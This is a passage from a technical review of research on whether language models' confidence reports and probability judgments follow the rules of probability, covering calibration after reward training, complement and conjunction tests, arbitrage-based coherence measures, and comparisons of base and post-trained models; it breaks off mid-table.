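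A model can retain some information about whether its answers are correct after reward training. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the RLVR model's stated confidence on HotpotQA distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, while the probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any readout they tried. On mathematics, though, answer probability was also close to chance.

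Lin and colleagues looked for evidence that GPT-3's stated confidence drew on something the model already had before SFT. With 50 examples in the prompt and no training, GPT-3 stated its confidence almost as well as after SFT on thousands, and 50 examples are too few to show which of many kinds of problem are hard. But a simple statistical model that saw only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did nearly as well as GPT-3 on questions with several right answers (Brier score 0.297 against 0.290), though clearly worse on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127). The SFT targets also depended only on the type of question, so the training never required GPT-3 to state different confidence in two answers of the same type.

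Prompting experiments on newer models are similarly ambiguous. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had four models play 50 rounds of a betting game with a proper scoring rule, then put the record of each model's results into later prompts. The record and chain of thought together lowered the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130 without changing the weights. Most of that drop came from chain of thought, which also raised accuracy from 64% to 78%. The record alone lowered the ECE only to 0.279, so the models could correct a general bias slightly when shown it.

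The separate classifier in the RLCR experiment is evidence that stated confidence is a learned report. The classifier saw only the question and the finished solution, yet on HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.66, close to RLCR's 0.69, so good performance on familiar questions doesn't require access to the answering model's own state. On other question sets the classifier fell to 0.58 while RLCR held at 0.68. This could mean that RLCR's confidence draws on something the classifier lacked, or only that reinforcement learning generalizes better. In CALIBER's 7B model, the question determined most of the stated confidence outside the training subject. Seeing its own reasoning and answer raised the model's confidence by an average of only 5 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

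Stated confidence is most plausibly a learned report that draws on retained information to a degree that varies between models. If it were purely a readout of that information, GPT-3.5's stated confidence should not have changed as much as it did when the request for it moved to a second message. But models probably don't just judge their answers as an outside examiner would, because that would not explain why one stated probability predicted the model's decisions so well in the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested.

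None of these experiments compared, question by question, the probability the base model assigns to an answer with the post-trained model's stated confidence in the same answer. That comparison would directly test whether post-training preserves the base model's credence. If it does, the two measures should still correlate among questions of equal difficulty, including those that both models get wrong.

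Another test would be to train the model on documents that contain new facts but don't mention confidence, and then ask how confident it is about those facts and about similar facts that the documents left out. If the stated confidence reflects the model's own credence, it should rise for the new facts and stay the same for the others. Confidence based on the type of question would be similar for both groups. A model from another family, given the same questions and answers, would be a useful control, because any accuracy it can match in the first model's confidence reports does not depend on access to that model's credences.

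## Tests of probability rules on deployed models

Standard training does not reward coherence directly, so researchers have to measure how closely a deployed model follows the rules of probability. They usually ask it logically related questions in separate conversations and check whether the answers are consistent. Most of these tests use the model's stated confidence. Results vary with the rule tested, the wording of the questions and, above all, whether the model can see its other answers.

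### Sums that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early systematic test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked for the probability of A, of B, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero for any coherent credences, including these two:

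$$c(A)+c(B)-c(A\text{ and }B)-c(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

$$c(A)+c(B\text{ and not }A)-c(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

All four models deviated in the same way. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, like the upper one, averaged close to zero. Sums with one more added than subtracted term, like the lower one, were positive, and sums with two more were higher still. Human judgments follow the same pattern.

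A model could produce this pattern by answering 0.5 to every question. The balanced sums would then equal 0, those with one extra term 0.5, and those with two extra terms 1. Zhu and Griffiths explain the smaller deviations they found with the Bayesian Sampler, a psychological theory of human judgment in which people pull every estimate partway toward 0.5. According to this theory, a person imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior expectation centered on 0.5. Let θ be the person's underlying probability for the event, which is coherent, and β the strength of the prior. The stated probability then has

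$$\text{mean} = \frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{N\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, the mean is 0.8θ + 0.1, so an underlying probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.14. In each sum, the θ terms cancel and only the 0.1s remain, so the average is 0 if the sum is balanced, 0.1 if it has one extra term, and 0.2 if it has two. The probabilities of a claim and its negation still sum to 1 on average (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), so a test of the complement rule alone would miss this kind of incoherence.

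Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so variance plotted against the mean forms an inverted U. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this shape, but the shape is weak evidence for the theory. Any quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so answers whose mean is near 0 or 1 cannot vary much, whatever produces them. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts coherent judgments, fits the models' answers about as well.

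The larger model in each family was more coherent and varied less, though none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-token training causes the human-like pattern, because predicting text can amount to implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden probability. Their experiment cannot test this, because all four models were chat models and post-training could also have caused the pattern.

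### Negations, narrower claims and broader claims

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) built a dataset of 517 claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o generated each claim along with its negation, a narrower version and a broader version, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tested six models on 400 claims and GPT-4o on 100, and averaged five stated probabilities for each claim.

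| Model | Claim and negation miss 1 by more than 0.10 | Narrower claim rated lower | Broader claim rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 59.5% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 59.0% | 74.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.5% | 54.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% | 45.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2% | 61.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 62.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% |

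Every model broke the complement rule by more than 0.10 on most claims, even though the prompt encouraged moderate probabilities when the model was unsure. That should have helped, since two answers near 0.5 sum to about 1. Asking the models to think step by step raised the average failure rate only slightly, from 72.1% to 72.7%.

The last two columns are harder to interpret because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, arguing that each narrower claim is strictly less likely than the original. But the entailment rule allows equal credences, and models often output round numbers, so some of these ties may not be incoherent.

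### Checks on forecasts

Coherence tests are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can check the answers yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%, and so should put its chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though we can't tell from the check which one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed many checks of this kind, and some of their forecasts had a sporting record getting worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

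A model can be very good at a task and still be incoherent. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who should win. Yet Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.05 on 20.2% of 200,000 such boards and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%. A search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling.

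In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to ten rules, including the complement, conjunction and total probability rules. They took questions from prediction platforms and news articles and had a language model write related questions. They tested eight models, with and without chain of thought.

Their measure of incoherence is also a guaranteed betting profit, but it differs from the arbitrage profit defined earlier. The bettor trades with a market maker whose payments follow log loss. If the claim has price p and its negation has price n, the profit is

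$$-2\log\Bigl(\sqrt{p(1-n)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,n}\Bigr)$$

The logarithmic measure is about 0.010 for prices of 0.5 on a claim and 0.6 on its negation, and about 0.057 for prices of 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum is 0.10 away from 1, so both give the same arbitrage profit, 0.05 per unit staked. The logarithmic measure is higher for the second pair because a price of 0.89 for the claim implies 0.11 for the negation, a rare event, which is eleven times the given price of 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

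Across models, more coherent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules, particularly those involving conditional probabilities, but coherence on other rules barely predicted the scores. A developer could use coherence as an early sign of accuracy on questions that will take years to resolve. But the correlation doesn't show that coherence improves accuracy, because a stronger model may be better at both.

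Another of their experiments suggests that coherence alone does little for accuracy. They built a forecaster that queries a model on several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove any guaranteed profit from betting against them. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. This is compatible with the proof that every incoherent set of credences scores worse than some coherent set, whatever the outcome. The proof covers the total score over all the related questions, so the forecast for any one of them can still get worse, and correcting a small inconsistency improves the total very little.

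### A model sold for its probabilities

The company TypeSafe offers a model, Jev, that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Users can combine these probabilities in automated decisions, where incoherence could make an action depend on how a question was phrased. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 items, the models judged whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, they judged what a medical study had concluded.

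Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label was right. They measured Qwen's credences by answer probability and, for some questions, also by stated confidence.

| | Jev | Qwen, answer probability | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
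| Mean distance from 1, label and negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean excess over 1, label and negation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| "Yes" to both label and negation | 31 of 480 | 4 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| "No" to both label and negation | 1 of 480 | 196 of 480 | 10 of 480 |
| Mean sum of the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Mean gap between "either of two" and the sum of the two | 0.138 | 0.158 | not measured |
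| Orderings broken by more than 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | not reported |

Jev followed the complement rule best, but it was not coherent. Its answers changed slightly when Li and colleagues repeated a question, but this noise alone would produce an average miss of only 0.013, about a fifth of the observed average. Jev also gave the same label probabilities that differed by an average of 0.091 between the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

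Qwen's answer probabilities leaned strongly toward "no", while its stated confidence leaned toward "yes". For the entailment label, which means that one sentence follows from another, the average answer probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Both readouts came from the same weights, so a violation measured here or in other studies depends partly on the readout and cannot by itself show that a model has incoherent beliefs.

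Saturation does not explain Jev's advantage. When Li and colleagues compared only cases where Jev and Qwen's answer probabilities gave similar credence to the label, Jev's sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.028 and Qwen's by 0.257. Jev's violations were largest when its confidence was low, while Qwen's were also large when its confidence was high.

The Bayesian Sampler's pull toward 0.5 fits some of Jev's errors. Because exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent credences must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for both negated labels and "either of two". Jev averaged 0.380 for single labels and 0.624 for "either of two", close to the 0.378 and 0.622 that would result from moving coherent credences 27% of the way toward 0.5. But the same shift would lower the average for negated labels to 0.622, and Jev's was 0.674. Qwen's answer probabilities were too low on all three kinds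 of question, which a pull toward 0.5 cannot explain because it would raise the single-label average.

The sample is small, and the test included only one ordinary language model, with its reasoning mode off. Li and colleagues used only one wording of each question type. Jev's probabilities for "not this label" and "either of the other two", which describe the same event, differed by an average of 0.060. This difference is about as large as Jev's violation of the complement rule, so some of its apparent trouble with negation may be general sensitivity to wording.

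### Betting against fourteen answers at once

Andrews and Sarkar used arbitrage profit to test a set of related questions at once, with a linear program that searches every possible combination of bets.

The researchers gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about its next return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. Excluding the impossible and certain events, these ranges can form 14 events, such as the return falling in the lowest range, in one of the middle two, or in any range but the highest. They asked about each event in a separate session and repeated the procedure for 100 combinations of stock and date.

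| | Lowest of the 15 models | Highest of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arbitrage profit | 0.002 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.199 (Mistral Small 3.2) |
| Mean Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 |

These arbitrage profits also measure how far the credences are from coherence. To make the 14 credences coherent, on average at least one must change by 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the smaller figure is too large to be a rounding error, because the models reported four decimal places and rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The earlier example of 0.4000 and 0.3833 against 0.8167 comes from this experiment, and its profit of 0.011 was about five times GPT-OSS-120B's average.

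Models with lower arbitrage profits also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But arbitrage profit separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in arbitrage profit and only 32 in Brier score.

The Brier score is insensitive here because it averages squared errors. If the profit is 0.2, some coherent set of 14 credences would score better whatever the stock does, but the improvement could be as small as 0.2² / 14, or about 0.003. Next-day stock returns are also very hard to predict, so one model is unlikely to be much more accurate than another.

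GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions linking two stocks or several days. Some increase in arbitrage profit was expected, because the bettor can ignore added questions, so adding them can never reduce the profit. They then kept the number of questions fixed and changed only how closely the questions were related. Profit was still higher for the more closely related sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

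**Information and instructions.** Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made its credences more coherent. Telling it to count those returns itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline about the company. Relevant information can therefore make a model's credences less coherent, even if it might improve each forecast.

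**Irrelevant remarks.** Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. In one note, the person mentioned having had coffee that morning. In another, they said their phone battery was at 70%, and in a third, that they had a gut feeling the probability was about 70%. Most of the notes increased arbitrage profit, some by a factor of about ten.

Anchoring on the number could explain part of this effect. Suppose a remark moves every credence a tenth of the way toward 0.7. An event at 0.30 rises to 0.34, but its complement stays at 0.70, so the two sum to 1.04 and a bettor can earn 0.02 per unit staked. Anchoring alone would then produce about ten times the usual profit. It cannot explain the effect of the coffee remark, which contains no number and still made the model less coherent.

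Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Its incoherence was therefore mostly stable rather than random. All of these prompt experiments tested only this model on stock returns, so the results may not apply to other models or subjects.

### When a model can see its other answers

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the arbitrage profit available from its probabilities almost to rounding error. Asking about each event together with its complement also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the model less coherent. The improvement therefore came from including the right related questions in the prompt, not from asking several at once.

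Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same effect with questions about politics, economics, technology and society. They tested whether three models gave two wordings of a question the same probability, gave all possible outcomes probabilities that summed to 1, and gave broader events at least as much probability as narrower ones. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the cases contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, this fell to 3 of 30 cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They counted any difference in probability between two wordings as a Dutch book, so the high rate across conversations includes trivial differences.

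Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a lasting, shared representation to apply them to. A model with its earlier answer of 0.62 in context only has to subtract that from 1 to give the negation 0.38. This makes the two answers coherent, but it doesn't make 0.62 a better estimate or show that the model would have given the negation 0.38 if asked about it alone.

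The same issue affects the best result on the complement rule. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of 78 questions about the 2020 US presidential election that an earlier study had asked people. They repeated the set 553 times, each time telling GPT-5 to answer as a person with a particular age, gender, education and home state. They treated "Trump wins this state" and "Biden wins this state" as negations of each other.

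| | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from 1, Trump and Biden | 0.00004 | 0.248 |
| Conjunctions rated above one of their parts | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| Disjunctions rated below one of their parts | 18.7% | 57.5% |

GPT-5 followed the complement rule almost perfectly, which Li and colleagues cite as a sign that larger models may be more coherent than the one they tested. But GPT-5's context included its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so its probability for one candidate was always in context when it gave the probability for the other. Those early answers were no longer in context for most of the questions about combinations of states, and it broke the conjunction and disjunction rules in nearly a fifth of cases.

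Visibility may not be the whole explanation. GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible outcomes in a pair of states also summed to 1 with an average error of only 0.001. Questions about the same pair came close together, so some of the relevant answers were probably visible to GPT-5, but the study did not test it without any memory. The rates in the table also count violations of any size, and GPT-5 almost never gave a conjunction a higher probability than both of its parts.

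Asking related questions together does not make every model's answers more coherent. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, its complement violations stayed at 0.064, and its answers changed no more than when they repeated a single question. This suggests that Jev answers each question without using its answers to the others.

### Inferring something the question leaves unstated

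Recent models mostly pass simple checks, so *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on a harder rule, the law of total probability. Under this law, a model's direct answer should match the one implied by its answers about each possible hidden cause.

In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each source has been right. It is unknown whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers.

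The residual is the difference in log-odds between the two, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The same difference in probability produces a larger residual near 0 or 1, so Potash kept the correct answers between 0.1 and 0.9, where saturation could not make the rule easy to satisfy.

A nonzero residual may only mean that the model's answers change with the wording. To distinguish this from persistent incoherence, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...". The residuals should scatter around zero if the model is coherent but unstable, and stay away from zero in every wording if it is incoherent.

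Let r̄_i be the average of the three residuals for question i, and let σ² be the average variance among the three residuals for a question. The average of three noisy values still has a noise variance of σ²/3, so Potash subtracts this amount:

$$\text{persistent residual} = \sqrt{\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}\Bigr)}$$

If every question had residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the noise would be 0.3 and the persistent residual would be zero. If the residuals were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the noise would be 0.1 and the persistent residual about 0.29. Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise also includes randomness from sampling.

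| Model | Mean size of residual | Noise | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

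The two routes to an answer differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same mean residual, but GLM's incoherence was mostly noise, which averaging several answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

The estimates of the persistent residuals are uncertain because they rest on only 83 sets of three wordings. They were clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Haiku 5.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was zero, but the data are compatible with a value as high as 0.14, so they don't show that Claude Opus 5.5 is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

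All seven models did well on short problems that stated every probability, with mean residuals of at most 0.055. They did worst on problems that combined several linked claims and used phrases such as "almost always correct" instead of numbers, where the mean residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Each model's probabilities for all the possible hidden causes typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, so checking only these sums would have missed most of the incoherence.

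**Reasoning length.** The two most coherent models reasoned the least, while DeepSeek, which came third, used more than 30 times as many tokens as either. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Across wordings, reasoning length had little correlation with coherence (−0.08 to 0.13). This comparison uses only natural variation in length, so it does not show the effect of turning reasoning off. Filbry and colleagues tested that in three open models and found that, without reasoning, the models' updates on new evidence were much further from the correct Bayesian updates.

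**Incoherence and accuracy.** Potash's items have known correct answers, so the test could also show whether incoherent answers were less accurate. The average error was two to five times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly inevitable, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. But the residual doesn't show which answer is more accurate. When the answers conflicted, the less accurate one was usually the direct answer for Gemini and the answer calculated from hidden causes for Haiku and DeepSeek.

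### Why these results cannot identify a training stage

All of these tests used finished models. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 3.2 differ a hundredfold in arbitrage profit, but they also differ in size, architecture, pretraining data and every stage of post-training. Potash found that the models tended to err in different directions and suggests that the failures come from each model's own training. This explanation may be right, but it does not identify whether pretraining, SFT, preference tuning or reinforcement learning is responsible.

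Jev's better coherence could come from the reinforcement learning that TypeSafe says it used to train the model for calibrated decisions. It could equally come from the base model, from other training on yes-or-no questions, or from the way Jev converts its internal scores into probabilities. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, and Li and colleagues had no earlier version of Jev for comparison.

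Some comparisons held a model's weights fixed and changed only the readout, the prompt or whether the model could reason first, often with large effects. Switching from answer probability to stated confidence reversed the direction of Qwen's errors, and one irrelevant sentence could multiply GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit by ten. A base model usually needs solved examples in its prompt, while a chat model gets its instructions in a special format. A difference in coherence between the two could therefore come from the prompts rather than from training. To tell which, a researcher would also need to test how much each model's coherence changes with the prompt.

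## Coherence compared across base, preference-tuned and reasoning models

No known study has tested one model against a set of probability rules after each of pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. A few narrower comparisons have found that larger base models update their credences more consistently than smaller ones, and that post-training can move the sum of a model's credences in a claim and its negation by tens of percentage points, in opposite directions for different model families. There is much less evidence on the effects of RLHF alone or of training for reasoning.

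### Updating on evidence in base models

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tests whether base models revise their credences as Bayes' theorem requires. In one example, the researchers measured the probability a model gives to "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is", both with and without an earlier remark by the speaker that they prefer reading "subtle irony". They also measured the probability of that remark when the speaker has already named Austen. They collected the same probabilities for other authors and for nine other categories.

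For two options c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compared

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

Under Bayes' theorem, evidence should multiply the odds of one option over another by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two options. If a remark about irony is four times as likely from someone who loves Austen as from someone who loves Dickens, it should multiply the odds of Austen over Dickens by four. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed changes, here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation. The gradient is the slope of the observed changes against the expected ones, and would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. The table shows a small and a large model from each family.

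| Family | Parameters | BCC | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14B / 1.6B | 0.477 / 0.595 | 0.351 / 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21B / 12B | 0.505 / 0.681 | 0.340 / 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7B / 10B | 0.594 / 0.688 | 0.295 / 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2B / 8B | 0.658 / 0.739 | 0.381 / 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1B / 15B | 0.667 / 0.743 | 0.390 / 0.482 |

Across all the models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The smallest Llama model nearly matched a Pythia model ten times as large, so size is not the only factor. The two families also differ in their training data, among other things. The BCC rose with scores on four of six capability benchmarks, but larger models generally score higher on those, so this adds little evidence beyond the correlation with size.

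The evidence that the BCC improves during pretraining is weaker. Imran and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of four Pythia models and found an upward trend that was not statistically significant.

Every model updated too little. With a gradient of 0.457, evidence that should multiply the odds by four multiplies them by only about 1.9. Part of this shortfall comes from scatter in the updates rather than from their small size. If the gradient is an ordinary least-squares slope, it equals the correlation times the ratio of the spread of the actual changes to the spread of the correct ones, so the larger Llama model's changes were about 62% as spread out as they should have been. Filbry and colleagues also found inaccurate Bayesian updating in deployed models, across model families and release years.

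The BCC doesn't test the complement or conjunction rule. It compares two options at a time, so it doesn't depend on whether a model's credences sum to 1, and none of the items contains a negation or a conjunction. Because it is a correlation, it also doesn't measure the size of updates, and a model whose every update was a third of the right size would have a perfect BCC of 1. The measured credence is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, in this case what a speaker will say about their taste in books. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match the beliefs that guide a model's actions. They tested no post-trained models.

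### The complement rule in eleven base and chat pairs

The largest comparison of coherence before and after post-training presents itself as a study of optimism. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam after attending most classes. In separate requests, they asked for the probability of the good outcome ("the student passes") and of the bad one ("the student does not pass"), from 0 to 100. Their measure, which they call Skew, is

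$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{good}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{bad})\bigr) = P(\text{good}) + P(\text{bad}) - 100$$

They interpret a positive Skew as optimism, but the formula treats the two outcomes identically, so Skew doesn't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that gives 70 to passing and 45 to failing has a Skew of +15, and so does one that gives 45 to passing and 70 to failing. Skew is exactly the amount by which a model violates the complement rule, positive when the two credences sum to more than 100 and negative when they sum to less.

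Cho and Koshiyama call the change in Skew between a base model and its chat version the "alignment effect". They measured it for eleven pairs, using stated probabilities and the same evaluation protocol for both versions. The table gives the average in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Average nearer to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | No |
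| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | No |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | Yes |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | No |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | Yes |

Post-training lowered the sum in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. This pattern is the study's best evidence that post-training matters and that its effect depends on the developer's methods. It does not show that post-training generally makes models more or less coherent, since the average deviation moved closer to zero in five pairs and further away in six, and its typical size rose from 11.8 points to 13.6. Cho and Koshiyama write that post-training compresses the bias in every Qwen pair, but it increased the deviation in the two smallest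 Qwen3 models.

An average near zero can also result from large errors that cancel out. Qwen3 14B's −0.1 could come from half of its pairs summing to about 110 and half to about 90. Among the 16 deployed models in the main part of the study, the standard deviation of these errors across scenarios was 6 to 12 points, so some cancellation is likely. The average distance from 100 would have been a more informative test of coherence.

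The base models' figures are less reliable than the others in this comparison. The Llama 3.1 base models produced a readable answer only about 60% of the time, and Mistral's only 11%. Even a readable number may reflect what usually appears in such a document more than any judgment about the student.

Like the calibration pairs, these comparisons cannot show which stage caused a change. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes that Llama's step from base to instruct model combines instruction tuning, RLHF, safety filtering and training on formats. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness.

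Cho and Koshiyama also tested the conjunction rule on five deployed models. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. When the researchers strengthened the evidence for an outcome step by step, the same models moved their probabilities the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training corrects simple rules more readily than longer chains of updates, but they ran neither test on a base model, so the low rates of conjunction errors could equally come from pretraining.

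### Preference tuning and sampled confidence

Matta and colleagues made the only direct comparison of how well models follow probability rules before and after RLHF. Interpreting this comparison requires some care with their tests, which they first ran on a Qwen reasoning model.

The test questions take two steps, such as "In which country was the director of *Fight Club* born?" The first step is to name the director, and the second is to say where David Fincher was born. The study's version of the conjunction rule requires confidence in the full answer to equal confidence in the correct first step times confidence in the second step given the first. Its entailment test requires confidence in the full question to be no higher than confidence in the second step alone, which should be easier.

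The three readouts gave very different results. Stated confidence missed the product rule by only 0.060 on average and failed the entailment test on 4.9% of questions, but these figures are low because stated confidence was nearly always close to 1. The incoherence appeared when Matta and colleagues added up the confidence a model stated in all the different answers it gave to one question. The total should be 1, but it was off by an average of 5.1.

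Answer probability was also saturated, and its total missed by 4.1, yet it violated the product rule by 0.268. Saturation hides violations only when all the credences are near the same extreme. A readout that jumps between extremes can do badly, because a credence of 1 in the full answer and 0 in one of the steps violates the rule by the maximum amount.

Sampled confidence was more spread out. It deviated from the product rule by 0.257 and failed the entailment test on 31% of questions. It always sums to 1 over all answers because it is each answer's share of the samples.

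Some of the 31% that Matta and colleagues treat as failures of the model itself may not be failures. A model could be certain, wrongly, that Ridley Scott directed *Fight Club*, and certain that Scott was born in England. It would then answer "England" to the full question with a confidence of 1. If told that the director was Fincher, it might be only 70% sure where he was born. This model would fail the entailment test, and it would fail the product rule by the maximum amount because it gave Fincher no probability of being the director, yet its credences would be coherent. Matta and colleagues define a correct answer to the full question as one that gets both steps right, but their readout counts only the final answer. A failed test can therefore reflect ignorance of the first step rather than incoherence.

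Sampling noise also adds apparent violations, because the researchers estimated confidence from 16 answers per question. If a model's true confidence is 0.8 on both the full question and the second step, which satisfies the entailment rule, the estimate for the full question will be higher than the estimate for the second step about 41% of the time. The researchers argue that noise is not to blame because violations grew as they drew more samples, but that result concerned sensitivity to rewording, not the entailment test.

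Matta and colleagues then compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia trained further with RLHF, on 200 questions per task. All three measures use sampled confidence.

| | Llama | Nemotron, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (RMSCE) | 0.365 | 0.325 |
| AUROC | 0.591 | 0.498 |
| Deviation from the product rule | | 15% larger |

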